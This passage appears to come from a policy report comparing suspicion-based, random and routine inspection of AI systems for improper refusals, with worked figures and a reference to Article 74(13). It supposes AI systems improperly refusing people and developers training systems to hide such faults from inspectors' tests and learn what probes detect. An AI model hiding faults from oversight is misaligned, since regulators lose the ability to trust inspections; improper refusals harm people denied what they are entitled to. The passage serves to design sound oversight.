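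Inspection on suspicion finds 15 times as many improper refusals as random inspection for the same effort. It works best when improper factors usually leave an outward sign and each inspection takes a lot of effort. But developers can learn which signs attract inspectors. If they trained their systems to pass paired tests, so that only 30 of the 200 improper refusals still looked suspicious, the inspectors would find 27 instead of 135 and might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

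A random sample of 500 refusals would still contain about ten improper ones, even if the developers had learned to hide faults from the output tests. Follow-up tests could confirm most of them, and the inspectors would know that the overall rate had not fallen. They also need that rate to interpret a flag, since the 27 percent in the example was calculated from the 2 percent of refusals that are improper. Random inspection is therefore most useful when faults are well hidden or nobody knows how common they are. It would need its own legal basis, because an authority would be unlikely to satisfy Article 74(13) by explaining that it had chosen a system at random.

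Routine inspection suits a model that makes decisions for millions of people, or one whose mistakes are irreversible. In the example, it would require inspectors to follow up 670 flags, most of them false. A better probe that wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of clean refusals would produce about 10 false flags alongside the 180 correct ones, making routine inspection much more attractive. But routine inspection would also give developers more chances to learn what the probe detects, so inspectors would still need to keep some probes secret.
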